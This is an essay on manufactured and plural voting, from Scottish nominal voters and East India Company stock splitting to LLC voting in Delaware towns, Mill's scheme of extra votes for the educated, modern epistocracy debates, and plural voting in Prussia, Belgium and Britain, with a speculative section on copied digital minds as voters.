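Scottish landowners could create county voters without giving them any land, even temporarily. A county voter had to hold land directly from the Crown, with either an old official valuation of forty shillings or a more recent one of £400 Scots (about £33 in English money). Scottish feudal law distinguished the right to be the Crown's immediate tenant, called the superiority, from the right to farm the land and take its rents, and the vote went with the superiority. A great landowner could therefore keep the farms, divide the superiority into pieces that each met the valuation, and grant each piece for life to a friend, who received a vote and a trivial annual payment.

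Parliament relied mainly on an oath to keep out nominal voters. From 1714 a voter might have to swear that he did not hold his title in trust for somebody else, and in 1734 Parliament strengthened the wording. Plenty of nominal voters swore it anyway, and could tell themselves it was true because they did own the superiority, even though it was worthless. A few dozen of them could decide a seat, since political agents who surveyed the Scottish counties in 1788 found only 2,662 voters in total. In 1790 the House of Lords, sitting as a court, allowed opponents to question voters about how they had got their titles instead of having to accept the oath, and many voters were removed from the rolls. In 1832 Parliament gave the vote to owners and tenants of the land itself, and the superiorities lost most of their political value.

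### Splitting stock in the East India Company

Shareholders also manufactured voters, by splitting their stock. The East India Company, which by the 1760s was becoming the ruler of Bengal, let its shareholders elect the directors every year. Anyone with at least £500 of stock had exactly one vote. The cap was supposed to stop a few rich men from controlling the company, but it also gave them a reason to split their holdings. A man with £10,000 of stock could lend it in £500 lots to twenty friends, who voted as he asked and then transferred it back. Robert Clive, who had made a fortune in Bengal, put about £100,000 into splitting for the 1763 election, enough for about 200 votes, but his side still lost.

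In 1767 Parliament required shareholders to hold their stock for six months before voting, except for stock acquired by inheritance or marriage. Splitters responded by starting earlier. Before the 1769 election, both sides borrowed heavily to spread stock among their supporters in time, and several of the organisers were ruined when the price fell that spring. The waiting period made manufactured votes more expensive and much riskier for the people who paid for them, but it did not make them rare.

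In 1773 Parliament raised the qualification to £1,000 and the waiting period to a year. It also relaxed the cap, giving two votes for £3,000, three for £6,000 and four for £10,000. The table shows how many votes a holding could yield when kept in one name and when split as finely as the rules allowed.

| Stock | Before 1773, one name | Before 1773, split | From 1773, one name | From 1773, split |
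|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| £3,000 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| £6,000 | 1 | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| £10,000 | 1 | 20 | 4 | 10 |

Splitting £10,000 of stock had multiplied its owner's votes by twenty, and now it multiplied them by two and a half. Parliament achieved part of this by openly giving rich shareholders more votes. If votes are strictly proportional to stock, splitting gains nothing, because twenty nominees together have the same number of votes as one owner. Giving every holder an equal vote is much fairer to small shareholders if the holders are independent people, but it also best rewards somebody who can invent holders.

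### Thirty-one votes in Newark

By the twenty-first century, creating a property owner was much easier than finding a cooperative tenant had been. A limited liability company (LLC) is a business that the law treats as a separate person, so it can own a house. In Delaware, people can form one quickly and cheaply.

Newark, Delaware, had a rule from the 1960s that let out-of-town property owners vote in elections involving tax increases, according to the Associated Press' *Newark Could Consider Law Barring Some from Voting Twice* (2018). By 2018 the rule applied to LLCs. *Only person with ‘heartbeat,’ not companies, should vote in Newark elections* (2019) explains that a resident who owned a house had one vote, but if she transferred the house to a new LLC, she could vote once for herself and again for the company.

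On 19 June 2018 Newark held its first referendum since 2001, on whether to borrow $27.6 million for a stormwater park and other projects. One man legally voted 31 times, once for each of 31 LLCs that owned 31 parcels of land. Delaware Public Media's *Legislation introduced to limit LLC votes in Newark elections* calls him a property manager, while Shannon (2019), in *Newark asks state to eliminate LLC voting rights from city charter*, calls him a developer. The local paper reported that the measure passed with broad support, so his votes probably didn't change the result.

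Newark's city council voted unanimously in 2019 to ask the state legislature to change the city's charter. Delaware Public Media described a proposal to limit each LLC representative to one vote, but the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill 109* (2019), which became law on 17 July, went further. It ended voting by artificial entities in the city's borrowing referendums and limited people who qualified both as residents and as owners to one vote. This remedy has a good chance of lasting, because an owner can no longer gain a vote by forming a company.

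### Hotels and family trusts in Fenwick Island

Fenwick Island, a small resort town on the Delaware coast, lets artificial entities vote for its town council. Non-resident property owners have been able to vote there since the town's incorporation in 1953, and in 2008 the legislature amended the charter to extend the vote to corporations, partnerships, trusts and LLCs that own property in the town. Each must be a Delaware entity and must appoint an adult US citizen to cast its vote, under a notarised power of attorney. Under the charter, officials must apply the principle of "one person/entity, one vote". A voter who is both a resident and an owner, or who owns several parcels, has only one vote.

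In October 2025, 214 entities were registered to vote, about 12 per cent of the town's voters, according to the ACLU of Delaware's *Appellant's Opening Brief* (2026). Entities cast 109 votes in the 2024 election, about 23 per cent of the total. One of the town's voters is a 65-room hotel (Nissenbaum, *In Delaware, corporations can vote in local elections*, 2026).

In 2024, four candidates stood for three seats, and the third-place candidate beat the fourth by only 55 votes (Spotlight Delaware, 2026). The ACLU, a civil liberties group, argues that the entities could have decided the result. This is possible only if they heavily favored the third-place candidate, and nobody has shown how they voted. If each of the 109 entities had voted for exactly one of those two candidates, at least 83 would have had to choose the third-place candidate for their removal to change the outcome.

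The ACLU sued the town in December 2025 under a clause of the Delaware constitution that reads, in full, "All elections shall be free and equal." It argued that votes cast for companies and trusts dilute the votes of human beings. An entity's representative has a legal duty to serve its interests, so in the ACLU's view the vote belongs to the entity, no matter who marks the ballot. The group also says Delaware is unusually exposed because it has over two million registered business entities, about twice its human population.

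The town's defence is that these voters qualify because they own property, and that the entity is merely the form in which they own it. The Town of Fenwick Island's *Appellee's Answering Brief* (2026) points out that human beings cast all the votes and that an entity with no property in the town gets no vote. Mayor Natalie Magdeburger, in a statement quoted in WHYY's *‘The stuff of science fiction’*, argues that owners who pay the town's taxes and must obey its ordinances should have a say in who governs them. She adds that most of the entities are family or marital trusts, which people set up to pass on their homes.

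A couple who own a beach house in Fenwick Island in their own names can vote there as non-residents. If they put the house in a trust on their solicitor's advice, and trusts could not vote, they would lose their say even though their connection with the town had not changed. But the town could protect them without giving the trust a vote. The charter of nearby Rehoboth Beach treats a natural person as an owner if they have put property into a revocable trust and also manage it as trustee. Parliament took a similar approach in 1695–6, when it gave the vote to the person who enjoyed the property held in trust.

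Judge Craig Karsnitz dismissed the case, *American Civil Liberties Union of Delaware v. The Town of Fenwick Island*, on 26 May 2026 (Karsnitz, 2026). He reasoned that each human voter has one vote, "no more or no less" than any entity, and that earlier dilution cases had concerned race or unequal districts. Delaware courts presume that the legislature's acts are constitutional, and he held that the ACLU had not overcome that presumption. He found the idea of faceless corporations running a small town "frightening and the stuff of science fiction", but thought legislators should deal with it. He also wrote that the "overwhelming majority" of the registered entities are trusts. That matches the town's account, but he gave it as background, and he ruled before any trial of the facts.

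### Can one person end up with several votes?

Spotlight Delaware reports that, unlike in Newark, a person can vote only once in a Fenwick Island election, whether as a resident or for an entity. Two campaign groups that supported the appeal, Free Speech For People and the League of Women Voters of Delaware, disagree. Their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) describes a resident who has an interest in a family trust and runs an LLC, each of which owns property in the town. The resident, the trust and the LLC are three voters under the charter, and the same person may control all three votes. An owner could gain more votes by dividing a plot and putting each part into a new company.

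The campaign groups argue that the charter limits each voter to one vote but does not limit how many voters one person can create. The charter's wording seems to support them. If an LLC is itself a voter, then two LLCs with the same owner are two voters, and the rule about owning several parcels does not make them one. Karsnitz's answer that every voter has equal weight does not address this objection, which is about who controls the votes.

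Officials could read the charter more strictly and let each human being cast only one ballot. The owner could then appoint a different agent for each company, and the brief argues that the charter gives officials no way to find out that the agents all work for the same person. Such an agent might be more dependable than a faggot voter, because the agent has a legal duty to follow instructions, while a servant with a forty-shilling field could defy his landlord and, after 1711–12, keep the field. The owner need not be eligible to vote. The brief's example is a sixteen-year-old foreigner who owns a Delaware company with property in the town.

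The brief calls artificial entities "infinitely divisible, highly manipulable, easily dissolved, but potentially immortal", and quotes the statement in *Reynolds v. Sims* that legislators represent people, "not trees or acres". Its evidence of actual abuse is weaker. It names nobody who has cast or controlled several votes in Fenwick Island, and relies instead on the 31 votes in Newark. It describes Newark's rules as identical to Fenwick Island's, but they applied to borrowing referendums, not council elections. The danger is real, but it is unknown how often such abuse happens in Fenwick Island.

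### The appeal and the amendment

The ACLU appealed in June 2026. The Delaware Supreme Court agreed to expedite the case, but returned to its normal schedule when the town cancelled its August election for lack of candidates. It heard the case on 23 September. On 13 November it paused the appeal so that the legislature could consider House Bill 430, according to the ACLU of Delaware. The bill would amend the state constitution to allow only natural persons to vote in any Delaware election. The bill passed for the first time in June 2026, but an amendment needs two-thirds majorities in two successive General Assemblies.

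The town had argued in court that legislators would not need the bill to amend the constitution if it already banned entity voting. The ACLU of Delaware's *Appellant's Reply Brief* (2026) answered that legislatures often write existing rights into a constitution to make them more secure, and quoted the bill's main sponsor in the state Senate as saying it would make an existing principle explicit. Neither argument settles much, because legislators may support the same bill for different reasons and courts decide what the constitution already means.

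In early December 2026 the appeal was still on hold, and the town's entities could still vote. The town expects its next contested election in August 2027. The ACLU has warned that the legislature may not take its second vote on the amendment until June 2028, in which case the hotel and the family trusts could vote again before their right to vote is settled.

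## What was Mill's case for giving some people more votes?

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill wanted to give some people several votes for their education, which he took as evidence of good judgement. He thought property was a terrible reason for giving people extra votes. In Newark, by contrast, one man could cast 31 votes because he controlled 31 companies that owned land. Mill proposed a scale of votes in *Thoughts on Parliamentary Reform* (1859) and defended the principle at greater length in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861).

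Mill supported giving the vote to nearly all adults, women as well as men, and expected this to happen eventually. He expected that most voters would then be manual labourers, and feared that they would know too little about politics and would pass laws in the interest of their own class. He proposed plural voting so that nearly all adults could vote without one class gaining control.

### One vote for a labourer, six for a lawyer

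The scale that Mill suggested in 1859 ran as follows.

| Voter | Votes |
|---|---|
| Unskilled labourer | 1 |
| Skilled labourer | 2 |
| Foreman or superintendent | perhaps 3 |
| Farmer, manufacturer or trader | 3 or 4 |
| Lawyer, doctor, clergyman, writer, artist or public official | 5 or 6 |
| University graduate or elected member of a learned society | at least 5 or 6 |

In 1861 Mill gave no figures beyond "two or more votes" and declined to commit himself to the details. He cared more that ordinary people should be able to understand the grades of voting power and accept them as fair.

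Mill supported plural voting only if everyone had at least one vote, because within a small electorate it would probably just create "an oligarchy within an oligarchy". He opposed giving extra votes for wealth because he thought that luck did far more than merit to make people rich, and that linking votes to money would discredit plural voting. He made an awkward exception for people who could already vote in more than one constituency, usually because they owned property there, and would have let them keep this advantage until a better test of education replaced it.

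Mill would have required a man who claimed extra votes for his occupation to have followed it for some time, "say three years", so that nobody could gain votes by taking up a trade in name only. Parliament had imposed a waiting period on honorary freemen for much the same reason. Members of professions with a serious entrance examination would get their extra votes at once. Anybody else, however poor, could sit a voluntary public examination and earn as many votes as the law gave to anyone.

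Mill also said that extra votes must be limited so that the people who held them, or the class most of them came from, could never use them to outweigh everyone else. He wanted every class to be "strong enough to make reason prevail, but not strong enough to prevail against reason". Baccarini and Ivanković (2015) point out in *Mill's Case for Plural Voting and the Need for Balanced Public Decisions* that he did not explain how officials should calculate the limit.

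### Power over other people

Mill argued that a vote gives the voter control over other people's government as well as his own. He thought nobody has a right to power over others, so a person's claim to it depends on how well he would use it. He was replying to democratic reformers, who argued that everyone has an equal interest in being well governed, and therefore an equal claim to control his own government. If two people share some business and disagree about it, one has to give way, and Mill saw no reason why it should be the one who understands the matter better.

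This is a good reply to anyone who bases the equal vote on a right to govern oneself. But the educated have no right to power over others either, so Mill still had to show that they would use it better. He largely asserted this. He reasoned, for instance, that bankers and merchants tend to be cleverer than tradesmen because their businesses are larger and harder to run. But someone can run a bank well and know very little about poor relief or war. Mill admitted that nobody can tell which of two individuals is wiser, but thought one could rank large groups with some accuracy.

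Mill also worried about class legislation, meaning laws that one class makes for its own benefit. A majority of labourers might, for example, try to equalise earnings or keep out foreign goods. Colonel Rich had predicted something similar at Putney, but he used the danger as a reason to deny poor people the vote, whereas Mill wanted them to vote without being able to win every time. This argument supports extra votes for any class that would otherwise always lose, whether or not it is educated. It favoured educated people in 1861 because they mostly belonged to the smaller class.

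Mill's remaining argument was that a constitution giving ignorance as much power as knowledge would teach citizens to undervalue knowledge, because people take many of their standards from their country's institutions. For this reason he called equal voting "in principle wrong" and not just risky. He blamed American institutions for the popular belief that any white man was as good as any other.

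Mill valued the vote partly because it taught labourers to care about the public good, but a labourer who sees his employer cast four votes to his one may stop caring. Baccarini and Ivanković cite the political theorist Nadia Urbinati's objection that plural voting could undermine people's self-respect, and add that some might protect their self-respect by losing interest in politics. They concede that this is speculation, and that labourers might instead study harder, especially if they saw people from their own background earning extra votes. J. Joseph Miller (2003) reads Mill more sympathetically in *J.S. Mill on Plural Voting, Competence and Participation*. He argues that, for Mill, taking part in politics educates people properly only when competence and participation work together, so plural voting would help the labourer to learn.

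### Why give everyone at least one vote?

Although Mill thought more competent people should have more votes, he called it "a personal injustice" to deny somebody a say in affairs that concern him as much as they concern other people. He argued that a man whom the state can tax, send to war and command is entitled to have his opinion "counted at its worth, though not at more than its worth". Mill thought that anyone would rightly feel insulted at having no vote, but that only a fool would feel insulted because wiser people had more votes than he did.

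A person's opinion might be worth nothing, however. In *What justifies electoral voice?*, Turner (2024) says he would not be surprised to be ignored if he emailed the manager of Manchester United with advice about Saturday's team, since he is no authority on football. A badly misinformed voter might even do harm, and counting that voter's opinion at its worth would then seem to mean leaving it out. The philosopher David Brink asked why having no vote should be such an insult if having fewer votes than others is no insult.

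Turner answers that a vote had two purposes for Mill. One was to influence policy, which takes competence, so competent people should have more votes. The other was to make Parliament aware of what a person needs and how he sees the world. A labourer knows his own needs and outlook better than any professor does, so he must have a vote even if he doesn't understand policy. Leaving him out is unjust because it implies that his interests are not worth asking about.

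This makes sense of much of Mill's thinking, though Turner does not claim that it explains everything. It works best with the lawyer Thomas Hare's system of proportional representation, which Mill admired. Under Hare's scheme, any group of voters large enough to reach a fixed number could elect a member, even if they lived far apart. In an ordinary single-member district, Parliament would learn little from the votes of people who always lost.

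Mill would have denied the vote to anyone who could not copy an English sentence and do a simple sum in front of the registrar, anyone who paid no taxes, and anyone who had received parish relief (public support for the poor) in the previous five years or so. He hoped these exclusions would become unnecessary, and suggested a small direct tax on every adult so that even the poorest would count as taxpayers. But he would have applied the literacy test even where the state had failed to provide schools. Turner suggests that, in Mill's view, a person with no education could not even use a vote to communicate his interests. This view is hard to reconcile with the idea that each person is the best authority on his own needs.

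### Did Mill mean plural voting to last?

In *The Place of Plural Voting in Mill's Conception of Representative Government*, Dale Miller (2015) argues that Mill did not intend plural voting as a temporary measure to ease the change from a restricted franchise to a universal one. Many scholars have read it that way, and Miller names seven of them.

Mill's 1861 text strongly supports the view that he was committed to plural voting. He wrote that he would still argue for it even if he were certain that equal suffrage under Hare's scheme would fulfil his best hopes, and he denied that he was proposing it as a temporary evil. The evidence for the opposing view comes from later. In a letter of 1865, Mill wrote that "for the present" he attached more importance to Hare's plan than to plural voting. Turner notes that in his *Autobiography* (1873) Mill conceded that plural voting might not be necessary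 if everyone had an adequate education. Dale Miller thinks Mill was probably quite convinced at first and began to waver several years later, which fits the dates.

Mill's reason for the extra votes affects how his argument would apply to digital minds. If the extra votes were only meant to make up for bad schooling, they should end once all voters are competent enough. If Mill thought more competent people should always have more say, the extra votes should continue however educated voters became, and graduates would rank lower if much more knowledgeable minds joined the electorate.

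### Rawls and the ship of state

John Rawls, though much concerned with equality, did not reject plural voting outright. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he compared the state to a ship at sea. He wrote that, as far as the comparison holds, political liberties are less important than the other freedoms that make up the passengers' good, and "plural voting may be perfectly just".

The philosopher David Estlund (2023) argues in *One Person, at Least One Vote?* that this follows from the rest of Rawls's theory. Rawls valued the vote mainly as a way to protect other liberties, such as freedom of conscience, so he allowed unequal votes if the people with fewer votes would accept this in return for better protection of their other liberties. Rawls thought Mill's argument had the required form, because Mill claimed that wiser government would benefit everyone, but Rawls did not say that the claim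 was true. Estlund adds that fierce resistance and the risk of abuse might be good reasons never to adopt plural voting, even if it is not unjust in principle.

Mill's scheme would have struggled to meet that condition in Victorian Britain. A labourer would have needed some assurance that lawyers with six votes each would protect his freedom better than he could with an equal vote. Yet Mill had argued that even well-meaning employers do not see workers' problems as workers see them, and Baccarini and Ivanković use this against him. Educated people then came mostly from the upper and middle classes, so they could hardly arbitrate neutrally between the classes. Baccarini and Ivanković think plural voting would, at best, have given each class a fair position from which to bargain.

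### Educated populations and educated voters

Estlund had developed his own objection in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003). "Epistocracy", a word he coined, means rule by the people who know best. He accepts that some citizens are wiser than others, but holds that a state must be able to justify its authority on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. He argues that people reasonably disagree about who is wise. For example, someone can reasonably deny that the pope has special moral knowledge, even if the pope does have it.

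Mill partly avoided this problem by giving extra votes for education, which is much easier to recognise than wisdom. Estlund grants that a well-educated population will tend to rule itself more wisely than a badly educated one, but it does not follow that a country will do better by giving its educated citizens extra votes. People who get degrees may also be disproportionately rich, white or male, and the biases that come with this may cancel out what they learned at university. If people who sought education were more racist than others, for example, and remained so afterwards, giving them extra votes could easily make decisions worse. A person can reasonably suspect something of this kind without denying that education is useful.

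Estlund calls this the demographic objection. The political theorists Ingham and Wiens generalise it. They argue that if a state selects voters for their observed competence, it will often also select for other attributes that make people less likely to vote correctly.

Jason Brennan, perhaps the most prominent modern defender of epistocracy, answers two versions of the demographic objection in *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* (2018). The first is that it is inherently unfair for some groups to have more voting power. Brennan replies that a concern for fair procedures does not lead to equal universal suffrage anyway. The second is that epistocracy would help advantaged groups and harm disadvantaged ones, and he replies that some forms of it avoid this problem altogether. His reply about fairness does not address Estlund's point that the favoured voters may make worse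 decisions.

Brennan's positive case goes further than Mill's. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011) he defends a "competence principle", under which any high-stakes decision the state imposes by force must be made competently and reasonably, by competent and reasonable people. He thinks universal suffrage violates this principle. He allows that restricting the vote may also be unjust, if some people could reasonably reject the competence test, but he considers that the smaller injustice. His argument starts from what voters owe to everyone who has to live with the result, whereas Mill thought every voter was owed a single vote.

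### Weights without an examination

In *Plural Voting for the Twenty-first Century*, Mulligan (2018) tries to keep Mill's conclusion and replace his occupations and examinations with mathematics. He begins with a theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. Suppose that a question has a right answer, and that each voter independently has a 60 per cent chance of finding it. A majority of 11 such voters will be right about 75 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. Defenders of democracy often cite this result. The usual version assumes that all voters are equally competent, however, and Mulligan points out that if they are not, equal votes are generally not the best rule. A voter who is right with probability *p* should have a weight proportional to

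log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

He illustrates this with a patient called Jones, who must choose between two treatments, only one of which will save him. Jones asks four interns, who are each right 60 per cent of the time, and a specialist who is right 75 per cent of the time. If he gives all five an equal vote, his chance of survival is 73.4 per cent, worse than the 75 per cent he would get from following the specialist alone. The formula gives each intern a weight of 0.41 and the specialist 1.10. The specialist then prevails unless all four interns disagree with her, and Jones's chance rises to 76.3 per cent.

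To use the formula in elections, officials would have to know how competent each voter is. Mulligan doubts that anyone knows what to put in an examination, and recalls the literacy tests that officials in the American South used to keep Black citizens from voting. He prefers the Q procedure, which estimates competence from past votes. It assumes a starting level of competence for each voter and uses it to calculate which option was probably right in each past election. It then raises or lowers each voter's estimated competence according to how often that voter chose the option that was probably right, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. In a simulation with seven voters and eleven elections, equal voting gave the right answer six times, and voting weighted by the Q procedure gave it all eleven times.

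Mulligan says he has no idea whether this would improve real elections, where a "right answer" is much harder to define. Officials would need a record of how each person had voted. He would keep the weights secret so that nobody could boast of a high one. Mill would surely have disliked the secrecy, because he wanted people to understand why others had more votes and wanted the law to honour knowledge in public.

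The Q procedure can also break Mill's rule that everyone should have at least one vote. Mulligan suggests that it amounts to plural voting of Mill's kind if officials rescale the weights so that the least able voter has one vote. But three of the seven voters in his simulation ended up with negative weights, and multiplying those weights by a positive number would leave them negative. When these voters voted for a candidate, they reduced that candidate's total, which is worse treatment than having no vote.

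Copies would cause a further problem, because the formula assumes that voters decide independently. Mulligan observes that brainwashed citizens who always agree with a despot add nothing to a collective judgement, and the same is true of copies that always agree with each other. Suppose Jones's four interns are one digital mind and three copies, which all give the same answer. Their combined weight of 1.62 always outweighs the specialist's 1.10, and Jones's chance of survival drops to 60 per cent. Researchers have extended Condorcet's theorem to votes that are not independent, so officials who knew which voters were copies could correct for this. The Q procedure would not correct for it by itself, because it treats agreement between voters as evidence of competence, and a large enough group of identical copies could get high weights just by voting alike.

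### A town with a six-vote mind

In a town of 1,000 people using a simplified version of Mill's scale, 900 people might have one vote each, 80 might have two and 20 might have six, for a total of 1,180 votes. The 100 people with extra votes would have 280 votes between them, less than a quarter of the total, so the scale would be well within Mill's limit.

Suppose that one of the people with six votes is a digital mind, and that each copy of it also receives six. The other townspeople have 1,174 votes in total. With 195 copies, the mind and its copies would have a majority, at 196 × 6 = 1,176 votes. If everyone had one vote, the mind would face 999 other voters and would need 999 copies. Copying is therefore about five times as effective under Mill's scale as under equal voting, and anyone who wanted to manufacture votes would choose to copy a mind at the top of the scale.

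When Parliament gave larger shareholders in the East India Company more votes, they gained less by splitting their stock among friends, because each friend held only part of it. Weighting votes by competence would instead increase the gain from copying a mind, because each copy would know everything the original knew and so qualify for all six votes.

Mill's other conditions would not help much. A copy of an experienced lawyer would already have the skill that three years of practice were meant to demonstrate. If officials still made it wait three years, it could take the voluntary examination instead. The limit on extra votes would take effect after 104 copies, when the people with extra votes would have 904 votes and the other residents 900. Officials would then have to reduce the scale. But Mill's limit applies only to people who dominate through their extra votes. After 801 copies, the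 same group would outnumber the other 900 residents even with one vote each, and the limit would no longer protect those residents.

In *Plural voting and political equality*, Latimer proposes letting voters choose who receives the extra votes, to avoid arguments about who is competent. This would not solve the problem either, because copies that agreed with one another could all choose a fellow copy. Estlund's demographic objection would also become more serious, because 195 new copies would all start with the same prejudices, while university graduates differ in some of theirs.

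A competence scale might favour digital minds over humans even if nobody copied them to win elections. Mill wanted his examinations to be open to "any person whatever", and digital minds might do better in them than almost any human. In 1861 his arguments about competence and class legislation both supported extra votes for the educated, because the people he thought least informed were also the most numerous. If digital minds became both the best informed and the most numerous, the competence argument would support extra votes for them, but the class legislation argument would support extra votes for humans. Mill called his limit on the power of the educated "an absolute condition", which suggests that he would have put protecting the weaker group first.

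Turner's reading of Mill gives a better reason not to award six votes to every new copy. A copy that still thinks exactly as the original does adds no new judgement about policy and can tell Parliament little about life that the original could not. But it has its own interest in not being switched off, and after a few years of separate life it would have other needs that only it could report. By then, on this reading, it would have the same claim to a first vote as Mill's labourer, whatever its examination result.

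## How did plural voting work where it was tried?

Several governments gave some voters more say than others, though no country adopted Mill's scale of votes. Prussia weighted votes by how much tax each voter paid, and Belgium weighted them by family, property and schooling. Britain let business owners and graduates vote twice. Northern Ireland let companies appoint voters in local elections while denying many adults a vote.

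### Three classes of Prussian taxpayer

In May 1849, a year after a revolution had forced him to accept an elected parliament, King Frederick William IV of Prussia imposed a new franchise by decree. Most men aged 24 or over could vote. Officials in each locality ranked them by the direct tax they paid and divided them into three classes. The highest taxpayers, who together paid a third of the total tax, formed the first class. The men who paid the next third formed the second, and the remaining voters formed the third. Each class chose a third of the electors, who then elected the members of the lower house.

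Every man cast one vote, so this was not plural voting in the strict sense. It worked more like malapportionment, with classes of taxpayers in place of districts. In the formula *w* = *v* × *s* / *n*, each class had the same *s*, but *n* was far larger in the third class. Becker and Hornung (2020), in *The Political Economy of the Prussian Three-Class Franchise*, describe a rural ward in Pomerania at the election of 1861:

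| Class | Voters | Tax paid (thalers) | Weight of one vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 601 | 80 |
| Second | 2 | 402 | 80 |
| Third | 160 | 498 | 1 |

Most gaps were smaller. According to Becker and Hornung, a first-class voter had on average about 17.5 times the voting weight of a third-class voter. In 1913, at the last election under the system, 4.4 per cent of eligible voters were in the first class and 79.8 per cent in the third, a ratio of about 18 to 1. But third-class voters were less likely to turn out, so each vote they cast counted for more. The first class cast 190,444 votes and the third cast 1,990,262, so one first-class vote equalled about 10.5 third-class votes.

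A man's class depended on how rich his neighbours were. The steelmaker Alfred Krupp was the only first-class voter in his ward. Bernhard von Bülow, the Chancellor of Germany, voted in the third class in 1903 because he lived in the richest ward in Berlin. In one Rhineland ward in 1861, three men each paid 270 thalers in tax. Officials put two of them in the first class and the other in the second, where he shared his influence with ten others.

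Voting was also public. The third class voted first and then had to leave the room, so an employer in the first class could watch his workers vote without being watched by them. Only about a third of eligible men voted in 1913, whereas 84.5 per cent of Prussian voters had turned out the year before to elect the Reichstag, the German national parliament, by equal votes and secret ballot.

In 1913 the Social Democrats won about 28 per cent of the votes for electors but only 10 of the 443 seats, while the German Conservative Party won 149 seats with about 15 per cent. These vote shares are approximate because officials had to guess each elector's party. The classes caused only part of the gap. The government had also barely changed the constituencies since 1860, although the cities had grown enormously.

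### Who gained from the three classes?

Prussia's voting system gave liberals a large majority in the early 1860s, although the king's ministers had wanted it to "generate Conservative votes" and historians have usually assumed that it served the Junkers, the landowning nobility of eastern Prussia. Becker and Hornung tested that assumption with all 329 recorded votes in the lower house from 1867 to 1903. They used a statistical method to place members on a scale by how often they voted together, and compared each member's position with how unequal voting power was in his constituency.

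Members from the more unequal constituencies voted more liberally. Concentrated landownership went with conservative voting, as the usual view would predict, but the effect of unequal votes remained after the researchers allowed for this. The effect was strongest where there were many large firms. Becker and Hornung suggest that as industrialists grew richer, their tax bills pushed other people out of the first voting class, leaving a few businessmen who could easily agree on a candidate. The government that set the rule for sharing out votes had no control over who would be rich forty years later.

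"Liberal" here mostly meant favourable to business. Members from unequal constituencies were more likely to oppose school fees in 1869, but they were also more likely to side with the liberals in a dispute over taxing dividends, where the liberals wanted the more generous deduction. The study compares constituencies within one unequal system, so it doesn't show how a Prussian parliament elected by equal votes would have behaved.

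In 1910 the Prussian government proposed a reform that the British weekly The Spectator (1910) said would "amount to very little indeed". The Spectator reported that about a hundred thousand people gathered at one of three protest meetings in Berlin that April. The bill failed because the left wanted the equal vote used in Reichstag elections and the conservatives would not go nearly so far.

In April 1917, Wilhelm II declared that there was "no room any longer for the three-class franchise", but he promised that reform would come only after victory in the war. According to German History in Documents and Images' *Wilhelm II's "Easter Message"* (1917), he put this too ambiguously for many people to believe him. The revolutionary government abolished the system on 12 November 1918, three days after he lost his throne.

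### One, two or three votes in Belgium

Belgium came closer to what Mill proposed. Until 1893, only about 138,000 men paid enough tax to vote. When parliament rejected universal male suffrage that April, the Belgian Workers' Party called a general strike, and soldiers and civic guards shot several strikers dead. Parliament agreed on a compromise within about a week.

Every man aged 25 or over received one vote. He received a second if he was at least 35, had a family and paid at least five francs in household tax. He could also gain an extra vote by owning property worth 2,000 francs, or savings or government bonds that paid 100 francs a year. A diploma from a higher secondary school or university brought two extra votes, but nobody could have more than three votes in total. Voting was compulsory.

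| Votes each | Men | Share of voters | Votes held | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 853,628 | 62.3% | 853,628 | 40.4% |
| 2 | 293,679 | 21.4% | 587,358 | 27.8% |
| 3 | 223,381 | 16.3% | 670,143 | 31.7% |

No voter had more than three times as many votes as another, a small gap compared with Prussia's. But men with more than one vote made up 37.7 per cent of the electorate and held 59.6 per cent of the votes, so together they could outvote everyone else. Mill's limit on extra votes would have forbidden this. He might have worried less about it here, because the men with extra votes included small farmers, shopkeepers and professors, who were hardly a single class.

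In Belgium's first election under the new rules, in 1894, the Workers' Party entered parliament with 28 seats. The Catholic Party won 104 of the 152 seats and governed alone until the First World War. Extra votes for fathers and small property owners probably helped it in the countryside, but so did the electoral system, which exaggerated the winner's lead until Belgium adopted proportional representation in 1899.

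Socialists kept demanding one vote per man, and held further general strikes over it in 1902 and 1913. After the First World War, King Albert promised to end plural voting. The constitution still required it, but parliament abolished it by ordinary law in May 1919 and amended the constitution only afterwards. That November the Catholics lost their majority. By then the voting age had also fallen to 21, and the country had been through four years of occupation, so it is hard to tell how many of the lost seats had depended on plural votes. Most Belgian women could not vote for parliament until 1949.

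### Second votes in Britain

British plural voting grew out of the property rules that had let Blackstone's rich man vote in several places. Graduates of some universities could also vote for their university's members of Parliament. General elections lasted for weeks, which gave plural voters time to travel. In 1892 the Liberal MP George Shaw-Lefevre told the Commons that he had five votes himself, that an Oxford tutor had voted eighteen times in 1874, and that he had heard of a clergyman who voted in forty places.

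Few people probably went to so much trouble, but their votes mattered in close contests. Officials of both main parties agreed that plural voting had won the Conservative side 29 seats in December 1910. The Liberals had passed a bill against it in the Commons in 1906, but the House of Lords rejected it, and the outbreak of war ended their last attempt.

In 1918 Parliament limited each voter to two votes at a general election, one for their home and the other for either business premises worth £10 a year or a university degree. All constituencies now voted on the same day. In 1931 a minority Labour government tried to abolish the second votes as part of a wider electoral reform bill. The Commons removed the clause on university seats by four votes, the Lords weakened other parts of the bill, and the bill lapsed when the government fell that August.

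Labour succeeded in abolishing plural voting in 1948, when it had a large majority. In Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (1948), the official record of the debate, the Home Secretary, James Chuter Ede, explained that 228,769 university voters elected 12 members. That was one member for every 19,000 voters, about a third of the usual number. A university vote was therefore worth about three ordinary votes, and a graduate who cast both kinds had about four times the weight of a neighbour with one ordinary vote. The City of London, the capital's financial district, had two members for 12,500 voters, of whom only 4,600 lived there.

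Chuter Ede argued that the vote should belong to ordinary citizens choosing a member together with their neighbours, and quoted Rainsborough's words at Putney three centuries earlier. A Labour colleague added that when Oxford lost touch with graduates, it kept them on its register until eighty years after they had enrolled, so that many of its voters were dead.

### Did Labour act for party gain?

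Winston Churchill, who led the Conservative opposition, accused Labour of breaking a bargain for a "small, fleeting electioneering advantage". In 1944 an all-party conference had agreed to keep the university and business votes and to give the local vote to seven million people who did not pay rates (the local property tax). Churchill thought the wider local vote had helped Labour win town halls across the country, and he complained that Labour had benefited from that part of the deal and then broken the other.

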